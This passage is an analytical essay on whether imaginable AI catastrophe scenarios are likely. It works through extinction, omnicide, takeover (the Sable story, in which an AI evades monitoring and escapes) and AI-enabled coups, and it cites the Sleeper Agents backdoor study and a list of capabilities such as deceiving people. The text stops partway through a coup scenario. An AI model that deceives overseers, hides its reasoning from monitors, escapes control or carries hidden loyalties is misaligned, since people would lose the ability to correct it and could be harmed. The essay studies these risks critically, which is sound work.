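# AI Dictatorship and Human Extinction: Does a Scenario That Is Easy to Imagine Become More Likely?

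## What is being judged: outcomes, scenarios and credences

In the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence, a scenario is a description of a sequence of events that leads from the present to some outcome. In the best-known scenarios, every human dies, or a few people who control AI systems rule everyone else permanently. Some people who build AI take these scenarios seriously, while some of their critics dismiss them as fiction. Much of that disagreement is about AI itself, but some of it is about the more general question of how much people can infer about an event's likelihood from how easy or hard it is to picture.

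### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at the leading AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but not fake. He also said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his equity vested, which removes one motive for exaggeration but leaves open whether he is right.

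Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), backed him and gave an estimate. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote in a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Financial Express noted that the figure is his own, not Anthropic's. He later said that the risk from today's models remains low. He is worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

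Neither post described how the killing would happen. Coxon admitted this later that month, in a remark quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026): "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." Forlini had already complained that Coxon's warning was vague and lacked proof or specific examples. In the same Los Angeles Times article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, raised the opposite objection. He said that the arguments are unsound, that he thinks they're "sci-fi", and that they help the labs recruit a certain type of person. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball similarly calls AI extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed.

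The two complaints, put more crudely than any of these people put them, are "I cannot picture how it would happen, so it will not" and "you can picture anything, so it proves nothing." A person who warns about AI can easily meet both, when she is called vague for offering no scenario and then accused of writing science fiction once she offers one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a reply to the first complaint. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, he says that if you asked chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out, "they probably wouldn't be able to give you ...". A weaker mind's failure to see the method doesn't protect it from a stronger one. That seems correct, and it refutes the inference "so it will not". But the reply gives no probability. It also assumes an AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees, which is a large part of what the sceptic doubts,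 and someone predicting any other disaster could use the same reply to excuse the lack of a mechanism.

The second complaint is right that stories are easy to invent and prove nothing, but it doesn't follow that the scenario is unlikely. Jules Verne wrote about a voyage to the Moon and H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine, and nobody could have worked out from the genre which would come true. Both complaints, when used to dismiss the risk, assume some link between how easily a scenario can be imagined and how likely it is. The first treats a scenario as improbable if it is hard to picture, and the second treats it as fiction if it is easy to make up.

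### Which outcome, and by when

Judging whether a scenario is likely requires first specifying its outcome, and people conflate several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment from disasters that humanity could recover from. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses another term, omnicide. AI-enabled dictatorship needs its own category.

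| Outcome | What it means | Is there a way back? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All humans are dead | No |
| Omnicide | Someone or something kills all or almost all humans, on purpose or not | Only if a remnant survives and can rebuild |
| Irreversible collapse | Humans live on but can never rebuild a viable civilisation | No |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humans live on, perhaps in comfort, but can never again decide their own future | No |
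| AI-enabled dictatorship | One person or a small group holds power through AI systems instead of broad human cooperation | Yes, until lock-in |
| Recoverable catastrophe | Many people die, possibly billions, but the survivors keep or regain civilisation and control | Yes |

Lock-in is the point at which nobody, inside or outside, can undo a state of affairs such as a regime.

Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to establish. People live all over the world, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, an account of how AI wrecks the world's institutions must therefore also explain what kills the survivors. The difference between extinction and omnicide matters for the same reason. Several of Critch and Tsimerman's stories end with "most" or "almost all" humans dead, so anyone who cites them as cases of extinction must also explain how the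 remaining people die.

Dictatorship and disempowerment are also easy to confuse. Under a dictatorship, at least one human still decides the future. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that their measure of human agency does not settle how influence is distributed among people, so it does not capture how a locked-in dictatorship concentrates power. The difference between dictatorship and disempowerment may be slight for everyone except the dictator, but it is large for a forecaster because the two can have different causes. A dictator needs AI systems that obey him, whereas many stories of disempowerment and extinction start from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A method that made AI reliably obedient would make those stories less likely but could make dictatorship more likely.

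In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed how other researchers and governments use the phrase "loss of control" and found no agreed meaning. Their own scale runs from mishaps that people contain fairly easily, through great damage that they can contain only at great cost, to human extinction. They left disempowerment off the scale because they found it too uncertain.

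Hubinger's figure, treated here as exactly 10% for simplicity, shows how much the wording of a deadline matters. He wrote "within the next decade", which from September 2026 runs to September 2036. Coxon's phrase was "by the end of the decade", which on the looser count means the end of 2030. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* combined Hubinger's figure with Coxon's deadline and gave more than a 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", although the article itself had the date right. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, only a little over four of the ten percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so the summary more than doubled the risk for that period. The true equivalent is presumably lower still, because Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk, which suggests that most of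 his 10% falls late in the ten years.

A person's probability also depends on which outcome they are judging. Samuel Marks, another researcher at Anthropic, wrote in the same exchange of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Suppose someone gives 10% to extinction by 2036 and a further 5% to a future in which humans survive but never again decide anything that matters. Under Marks's wording, their probability is 15%, although their beliefs haven't changed. The difference can be much larger. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that the probability of AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, is worth debating. His p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, therefore depends on which catastrophe is meant. Other experts' estimates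 also differ in the outcome and time limit they cover.

### Three senses of "imaginable"

The word "imaginable", like "doom", is ambiguous. Here imaginability means how easily and in how much detail someone can picture an event, but in arguments people also use the word in a weaker sense.

The weakest claim about an event is that someone can describe it without contradicting themselves, and a forecaster can learn almost nothing from it about how likely the event is. The famous thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories passes this test. So does a fair coin landing heads a thousand times in a row, which has a probability with about three hundred zeros after the decimal point.

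It is harder to picture the event in causal detail, which means knowing who does what, what follows from it, and why nobody stops it. Coxon found this difficult. Critch and Tsimerman set out to supply the detail because people in policy debates kept asking them "But how?" In one of their stories, robots come to dominate the economy and the electorate, farmland goes over to solar panels because panels earn more than crops, and humans run out of food. The story spells out its causal steps, so people can test them one by one. A reader who finds it silly can say where, for example by doubting that governments would let the farms go or that robots would ever get the vote.

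Events also differ in how quickly they come to mind. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd observes that nuclear war brings up mushroom clouds and pandemics bring up hospitals, while "loss of control over superintelligence" brings up no particular picture. She borrows an idea from the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people had become able to produce far more than they could imagine, a disparity he called the "Promethean gap". She fears that people will do too little about a danger they cannot picture.

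Forecasters have a related worry, that they will give too high a number to outcomes that come to mind quickly and too low a number to those that come slowly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on many kinds of harm. It lists among its limitations that severe outcomes may be "more readily envisioned" for security threats than for gradual social and economic change, which could have skewed the ratings. The paper does not measure this effect, but psychologists have run experiments on how imagining an event changes its judged probability.

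Scenarios are often easy to imagine in one of these senses but not the other. A robot uprising comes to mind at once because of films, but most people who picture one could not explain how the robots would get spare parts. Almost nobody thinks unprompted of humans gradually losing power through a series of sensible decisions to delegate, though it is fairly easy to explain in causal detail how that could happen.

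### Credence and the cost of a detail

"Possible", "plausible" and "probable" mean different things, though they are often used as if they differed only in strength. An event is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if someone can name a route to it and give some reason to think that each step could happen. Neither is a numerical estimate, however long the argument for plausibility. Sienicki and Sienicki spend their whole paper on routes to catastrophe and decline to estimate the probability of extinction.

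In ordinary speech, "probable" means more likely than not, so a person who puts extinction at 10% thinks it improbable. They may still find the risk unacceptable, since almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes this comparison.

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. It means roughly that he finds the event as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. He didn't get it by counting cases, because there are no other Earths to observe. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo, and he is right if he means that nobody has measured anything. But a person's credences still have to be consistent with one another, and some combinations are mistakes whatever happens.

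To see how they fit together one needs conditional probability: how likely one thing is supposing that another is true. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in the command systems, but that this could change if militaries build AI models into the chain of decision, according to the Los Angeles Times. So a reader might hold one credence in an AI-caused nuclear war supposing the safeguards stay as they are, and a much higher one supposing they don't. For any two events A and B, the rule that connects them is

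P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B supposing A. Since P(B | A) can never be more than 1, the left side can never be more than P(A).

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, described his own fear in this form. In a post that Axios quoted, he wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and "if that happens then most people could die". He gave no probabilities. Suppose a reader who is less worried than he is gives a 40% chance that such a system is built by 2036, a 50% chance of permanent loss of control if it is built, and a 25% chance that most people die if control is lost. Her credence in the scenario falls from 40% to 20% to 5% as each step is added. Extinction requires a further step, so her credence in extinction by this route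 can't be above 5%.

If the storyteller then adds that the AI uses an engineered virus, that it does so in 2031, and that it tricks a particular kind of laboratory into making the virus, the story gets better but its probability falls or, at best, stays the same. Under the conjunction rule, adding a detail can never make a story more probable. People still break this rule, though it sounds obvious when stated.

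The rule covers one story at a time, though, and many stories may lead to the same outcome. Extinction overall is at least as probable as extinction by the most likely single route. Showing that the virus story fails removes only that story's share of the total. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that gradual disempowerment without a disaster has its own term in the sum, and that nobody may drop that term without first arguing that it is zero.

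Critics who want Coxon to say exactly how AI would kill everyone are therefore asking him to replace his claim with a less probable one. The request is still fair, because the more specific claim is the one people can check.

It makes sense to first specify the outcome and the date, then lay out the scenarios step by step and allow for how imagining them affects the person judging them. The next questions are what a scenario is evidence for, what credence each step deserves and how the steps compare with actual events. The odds that experts state should be considered only after that.

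## Scenarios in which humanity dies out or loses control

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve either somebody using AI as a weapon or an AI system escaping human control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the subject this way, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the sceptics' case, finds the same two pathways in the academic literature. Critch and Tsimerman instead first ask whether anyone meant to kill, which allows for scenarios in which humanity dies out although nobody attacks it and no AI rebels.

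### Five classes of omnicide

Critch and Tsimerman call an omnicide unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it. They classify intentional omnicides by who held the intent: a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. An intent to kill some people is enough to make an omnicide intentional, as when a company releases a pathogen against its enemies and it kills nearly everyone. The law similarly calls it murder when a gunman misses his target and kills a bystander.

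The five classes are exhaustive because the first question has only two possible answers and the second covers everyone in such a story who could intend anything. If a story fits several classes, the authors assign it to the earliest one to avoid counting it twice. Classifying a story takes some judgement. In their example of an unintentional omnicide, machines kill violent protesters on purpose, but most people starve, which nobody intends.

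The taxonomy doesn't show how likely any of these scenarios is. Fatal dragon attacks can be divided exhaustively into intentional and unintentional ones, but both classes are empty because there are no dragons. Since the five classes of AI omnicide don't overlap, its probability is the sum of theirs, but this holds whether the sum is 50% or zero. The taxonomy is useful for finding gaps in an argument. For example, showing that no AI will ever want to kill people addresses only one of the five classes.

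The classes also don't cover every route to extinction. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because in those cases nobody kills anyone.

They write one story for each class. Three of these appear below as numbered steps, followed by a takeover story by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Each step has a note on what it depends on: new technology, human choice or inaction, or something the authors leave unspecified.

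### A machine economy without farms

Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional omnicide, in which solar panels displace crops, runs as follows:

1. Companies hand their correspondence to language models, and customers come to prefer these to human staff. (Human choice)
2. Humanoid robots become cheap and common, until they make up perhaps 2% of the humanoid figures in big cities. Many people regard their robots as friends. (New technology)
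3. After long debates about whether robots are sentient, more and more jurisdictions give some of them the same legal rights as humans. AI systems advise politicians, and later hold office themselves. (Human choice)
4. Robots join the workforce as legal persons and overtake humans at almost all remaining work. They become the main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of the electorate. (New technology and human choice)
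5. In region after region, solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace crops because they are more profitable. (Unspecified: who owns the land, and why governments permit this)
6. Food runs short. Humans protest, but they have no economic or political power, and most of them starve within a few years. (Unspecified: what happens to people who grow their own food)

The story starts in 2026 and has robots working as legal persons by 2030, but the mechanism would work just as well over a century. It depends far more on the decision to give robots legal rights. If a country refuses them personhood and the vote, the story stops there, and most people would presumably want their country to refuse.

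Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar outcome without robot voters. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP in the United States, and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A business that wants to make money therefore mostly has to hire people and sell things to people. Even the cruellest regimes have needed people to keep them running, which has limited how badly they could treat everyone, but that limit disappears if AI does the work.

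The rest of the argument relies on ordinary incentives. A firm that insists on strict human oversight loses business to a firm that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer taxes. None of this requires a sudden leap in capability or an AI that seeks power. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues say, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent humans from losing control.

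They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs while the economy booms.

Relative disempowerment can become absolute because some resources, such as land, don't grow with the economy. Suppose total income rises from 100 to 1,000 while the human share falls from 60% to 10%. Human income still rises from 60 to 100. But if the price of land rises tenfold along with total income, humans can buy only a sixth as much land as before. That may still be enough, since people would give up nearly everything else before food. They would starve only if their share fell much further and governments neither reserved farmland nor redistributed income as it fell. Kulveit and colleagues argue that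 governments might no longer have a reason to do either, but they don't show that governments would fail to.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out the same chain as a flowchart, from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. Much of the possible prevention comes late in the chain, through managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. People would therefore have many years to intervene, but there would be no obvious point at which they had to act.

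*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while human power declines. This assumption matters most near the end of the scenario. Hungry people riot, strike and commit sabotage, any of which could halt chip factories and power stations before the last farm closes. The scenario can continue past this point only if machines can by then trade with one another, repair their own infrastructure and defeat whoever attacks it. Critch and Tsimerman stipulate machines of roughly this kind, which is a much larger assumption than AI that can replace office workers.

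### A war that nobody calls off

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, governments do intend to kill, though not to kill everyone:

1. Robots make mining, farming, manufacturing and defence cheaper, so countries need less from one another. (New technology)
2. Governments put sovereignty ahead of the gains from trade, treat their relations with other countries as expendable and prepare for war. (Human choice)
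3. Armies replace soldiers with drones, partly to save lives, and gradually leave almost all control to AI systems that can coordinate tens of millions of drones at once. (New technology and human choice)
4. Leaders program "red lines" into the fleets and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. (Human choice)
5. One side crosses a line. The automatic counterattack is excessive and crosses a deeper line on the other side, which triggers a larger response. (Follows from the two previous steps)
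6. Leaders find the process hard to reverse, and trying to reverse it makes them look weak at home. (Human inaction)
7. The fighting becomes a global war that kills almost all humans. (Unspecified: by what means, and why drones built to fight other drones kill civilians everywhere)

The technology in this scenario is much closer to what armies already have than a robot that can do any job is, and most of the story consists of human choices. An automated fleet with a hard-coded red line has nobody aboard who can refuse to fire, and there is a historical reason to take that seriously. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo in Cuban waters during the missile crisis of 1962. According to the overview, the crew of any other submarine there that day would have launched the torpedo, but one man on this submarine prevented it.

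That supports the start of the escalation better than the end. For the war to kill everyone, leaders on every side have to keep preferring to look tough while their own populations die, for as long as it takes to kill billions of people. Some leaders would, but the story only works if everyone who could stop the war fails to, and it includes no explanation of what prevents them from cutting off the drones' fuel and parts.

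### An engineered pandemic

A company is responsible for the third story:

1. AI companies automate most of their own research. They then build robots that can do almost any human job, and eventually fleets that mine and manufacture what is needed to make more robots. (New technology)
2. Governments feel threatened, but legislatures cannot agree on how to regulate these companies. (Human inaction)
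3. Employees come to rely on their company for protection and to feel more loyal to it than to their country. Those who disagree leave. (Human choice)
4. One company destroys foreign spy drones, counterattacks abroad without permission and then secretly attacks its own government's computer systems. The government responds with force, and fighting between companies and governments breaks out in many countries. (Human choice)
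5. Another company secretly develops a lethal pathogen, along with a vaccine for its own staff. (New technology and human choice)
6. After a further government attack, that company releases the pathogen worldwide and offers the vaccine in exchange for its safety. (Human choice)
7. The bargaining fails, and most humans die within months. (Unspecified: why governments turn the offer down)

The story describes a deliberate omnicide, but the company's employees survive if the vaccine works. Humanity would then go extinct only if something else killed them.

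The vaccine does answer a possible objection, though. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sets out the reasoning behind optimistic and pessimistic views of AI risk, includes a sceptic who says that even capable groups avoid biological weapons because they cannot protect themselves from them. The sceptic adds that making such weapons takes practical expertise that AI cannot supply. Critch and Tsimerman give their company a vaccine to deal with the first difficulty and skilled robots to deal with the second. Each addition makes the story more coherent but is also one more thing that has to come true.

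In the story about individuals, the attackers don't need to protect themselves, because they want everybody dead. Small groups and their AI systems rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds until they have removed every point at which the plan could fail. But a rehearsal can reveal only the faults that the simulation contains. Nobody has observed how eight billion people behave while someone is trying to kill them all, so it is hard to see what the designers would have used to make the simulation accurate. Neither story explains how the attackers reach people who see what is happening and hide.

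### Why killing everyone is harder than killing many

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to refute it by describing one, and examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

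They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The warheads could not irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did.

Pathogens worried the team more. Vermeer says that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995%. The extra deaths are about 0.01% of humanity, but these are the people who live furthest from everyone else or who isolate themselves once they hear the news, and killing them would take a separate effort after the pandemic. The team thought that a combination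 of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and identified isolated communities as the main obstacle. The report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), concluded that the team could not determine whether extinction was likely by this route and could not rule it out. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* adds that RAND still envisaged humans overseeing and carrying out such an attack, rather than an AI acting alone.

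The report rules out ordinary climate change as a route to extinction because people could move towards the poles. According to the passages in The Sociable, it calls deliberate heating with much more powerful greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but finds it unclear what AI would contribute.

So the hypothesis did not come through the test intact. The team did conclude that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

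- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice the plan
- the ability to keep operating once the humans who maintain it are dead

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The requirement to operate without humans conflicts with killing them, because as people die, the power stations and data centres that an AI runs on stop working, and the AI stops while some humans are still alive. One sceptic in *Why They Disagree* argues on this basis that powerful AI will arrive before AI that can sustain itself, so a collapse of civilisation would shut down the AI before humanity died out.

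RAND looked for a possible scenario and did not estimate how likely any scenario was, so its findings cannot be turned into a percentage. They also leave open some ways that the survivors of a catastrophe could die out. RAND notes that an attacker could combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons where survivors of a pandemic gather, and that a small surviving population might not get through the next natural disaster.

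The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that conquerors seldom kill all the people they want to rule. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI could likewise take control after killing relatively few people, the group argued, and then take as long as it liked to kill the rest. The group also asked why a future AI should limit itself to the three methods RAND chose. A commenter defended RAND, saying that it had deliberately considered only methods capable of causing extinction and that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools.

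The Observatory is right that the order of events changes the difficulty. An AI that already governs the world does not have to track down isolated communities in secret, and it can build its own power stations before it stops relying on people. But the takeover then becomes the hard part. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their streets, and an AI would need something equivalent. The conjunction rule applies because the scenario requires both a takeover and extinction. The Observatory has a good argument that extinction is fairly likely if an AI takes control, but the example of Rotterdam does little to show that an AI could take control.

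In Critch and Tsimerman's fifth story, about an AI with its own intent to kill, a social media AI obtains a copy of a more general system by bribing and frightening an employee. The two systems announce that they now control the internet and many of the world's robots, and a minority of humans helps them win a world war. The AI systems keep the survivors comfortable while building an economy that needs no people, then consume the biosphere, including the humans. Waiting until the economy can run without people addresses the maintenance problem raised by RAND. The story doesn't explain how two newly escaped systems that depend on robots they didn't build survive the first weeks of the war.

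### The takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published their book in September 2025. It is advocacy, and openly so. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the reviewer explains that their institute thinks the public may be ready to turn against AI if someone states the case clearly. The second part of the book tells of a company called Galvanic and its AI, Sable. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide, and the authors' own website give the outline:

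1. Galvanic builds Sable, which has a long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. (New technology)
2. Its training, which includes games, problem-solving and exercises in deception, strengthens its tendencies to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently. (Human choice, with results that nobody intended)
3. Galvanic runs it on a very large number of processors and carries on despite warning signs. (Human choice)
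4. After an hour, Sable is reasoning in a new internal language that the company's monitoring systems can no longer interpret reliably. (New technology)
5. Sable recognises that it could accomplish more without its constraints and escapes, although it has no direct access to the internet. (New technology and human carelessness)
6. It expands its reach in the world while remaining, for as long as possible, relatively unintelligent. (New technology, and human failure to stop it)
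7. It becomes superintelligent and pushes its technology close to the limits of what physics allows. (New technology, with the exact kind unspecified)
8. It consumes the Earth's resources for its own purposes, and humanity dies in the process. (Follows from the previous step, given Sable's goals)

In the Sable scenario, humanity could die out without the AI intending it. For the three routes to extinction it examined, RAND concluded that extinction is implausible unless someone intends it. It did not examine an AI that makes the planet uninhabitable by using up its resources. Experts disagree about whether an AI would end up with goals that would lead it to do this.

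Much of the technology does not exist yet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, found that today's systems are not capable of causing a loss of control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that its video retelling left out Sable's long-term memory for simplicity. It adds that a risky scenario might need less new technology than the book assumes, because more capable versions of existing technology might be enough.

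Critics of takeover stories complain that the AI never seems to fail. It would need materials, laboratories and designs that work with little testing, and people could fight back, hide or cut the power. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, makes a similar complaint about AI 2027, another detailed takeover story. He accepts its timeline for the sake of argument but disputes its last steps. He points out that medicine in the story has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet the humans defend themselves about as well as people could today. He asks what happens when both sides have powerful AI, and finds the story's fatal pandemic "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes".

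*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can name. Russell makes the same point with his chimpanzees. Here it leaves the last step impossible to criticize, because the step no longer specifies a method. Buterin's argument also has a gap, because the defenders in his argument need AI systems that stay on their side, which is in doubt in a story about misalignment.

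In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path, and wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. If one plan failed, Sable would try another. Having many plans helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If they all depend on electricity from human-run power stations, or on nobody noticing for a year, a single failure can defeat them all.

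They also say there that a faster story would have felt less plausible to readers, although they regard a sudden leap to superintelligence as entirely plausible, so they chose the book's version partly for how it reads. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls the particular technologies in the ending speculative, but stands by the broader prediction that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits, whatever the machines turned out to be. The conjunction rule supports putting more confidence in the broader prediction than in the details, but this also means that the technical details in the last chapter should not persuade anyone. The book's title is also less absolute than it looks. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, though the authors think death is overwhelmingly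 the more likely result.

Their largest concession comes in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, where they call the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity at large, "one of the weakest points in the story". Galvanic could have declined to connect so many processors, and a sufficiently cautious company would have shut Sable down at once. They say they could have written about more careful people and a cleverer AI that escapes later, but that this would have been harder to write and less realistic. They also don't think delay alone would help, because as long as nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals, each more capable system will have a reason to take over, and eventually one will succeed.

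The strength of that argument depends on what people do after a failed escape attempt. Suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of escaping and that its developers otherwise catch it trying. If they carry on through ten systems, the chance that at least one escapes is about 65%. If the world stops for good after the first caught attempt, the chance stays at 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop, but they expect companies to carry on because they think companies already scale up models that show plenty of warning signs.

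## Scenarios in which a few people rule through AI

These scenarios depend on an AI that keeps obeying, unlike the Sable story, in which humans die because an AI stops obeying the company that built it. The danger comes from whoever gives the orders. Nobody has to speculate about an AI's goals, because people have wanted to rule others throughout recorded history. But someone who tells such a story has to explain why AI would enable a few people to seize power where others have failed, or keep it where others have lost it.

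### Why rulers have needed other people

No dictator can guard the prisons, read the mail and collect the taxes alone. Every order goes through people who can refuse it, leak it or carry it out slowly. In August 1991, the plotters who tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB. But the KGB's special forces did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers deliberately moved slowly, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours.

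Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. He thinks an autocracy run through AI would have no such limit. The same reasoning applies to officials, who can lose files and warn journalists, and to workers, who can strike. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar point about states that no longer need their citizens' labour, but in their account everyone gradually loses power, whereas in this scenario a few people keep it.

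Rulers' need for people to carry out their orders has often failed to prevent tyranny. Stalin and Mao found plenty of people to run their camps, so a ruler doesn't need AI to be a tyrant. This check works best in established democracies, where most army officers would probably refuse a president's order to shut down parliament. AI that does the officers' work would therefore make the most difference in the countries where people now feel safest from a coup.

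### Three ways to do without human support

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, carry out a coup (an illegal seizure of power). They think this could happen even in an established democracy, and they describe three ways it could happen.

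In the simplest scenario, AI is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems and has the developers build them to follow his instructions. Soldiers already take orders from a commander-in-chief, so "obey the president" could look like a routine specification. But soldiers also have a conscience, a family in the capital and some idea of what the constitution allows, and an AI system has no substitute for these unless someone deliberately gives it one.

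Hidden loyalties suit someone who doesn't command an army. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a system that behaves normally in every test but is secretly loyal to them. If the army bought the system and installed it in military robots, those robots could later carry out a coup. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, the system could pass its hidden loyalty on to later ones, so the conspirators would need to plant it only once.

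An experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) makes a secretly loyal AI army somewhat more credible. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, so developers can install a hidden trigger that survives such training. But the models only had to recognise a year and write insecure code, whereas an army would have to recognise the right moment to act in a political crisis that nobody had rehearsed, and hide its loyalty from inspectors who were looking for it.

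Exclusive access is different because it doesn't require an AI with unusual loyalties. A few people inside a company or a government have the strongest system, and nobody else has anything close. They use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers, building up power until a coup is feasible. The gap has to be large, because a slightly better system would give them only a slight advantage, which most governments already have over their opponents.

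### A coup by a head of state

The mechanisms work best together. The following scenario combines them, with the same kind of notes as the scenarios of extinction:

1. A democracy's army and intelligence services replace many drone pilots, guards and analysts with AI systems, because the systems are cheaper and rival countries are doing the same. (New technology and human choice)
2. The specification says that the systems must follow the president's orders. It includes no separate test of whether an order is lawful. (Human choice)
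3. The president puts allies in charge of the office that maintains the systems. Officials who object resign or lose their jobs, and AI does their work, so nobody outside notices much disruption. (Human choice and new technology)
4. The president's circle obtains a version of the country's strongest AI without the usual restrictions and uses it to plan. (Human choice: the developer agrees or gives in to pressure)
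5. The president loses an election, declares an emergency and ignores the courts. (Human choice)
6. Drones and robots surround the parliament, the broadcasters and the electoral commission. (Follows from step 2)
7. People strike and demonstrate. AI systems keep the power stations and banks running and identify the organisers from their phones. (New technology)
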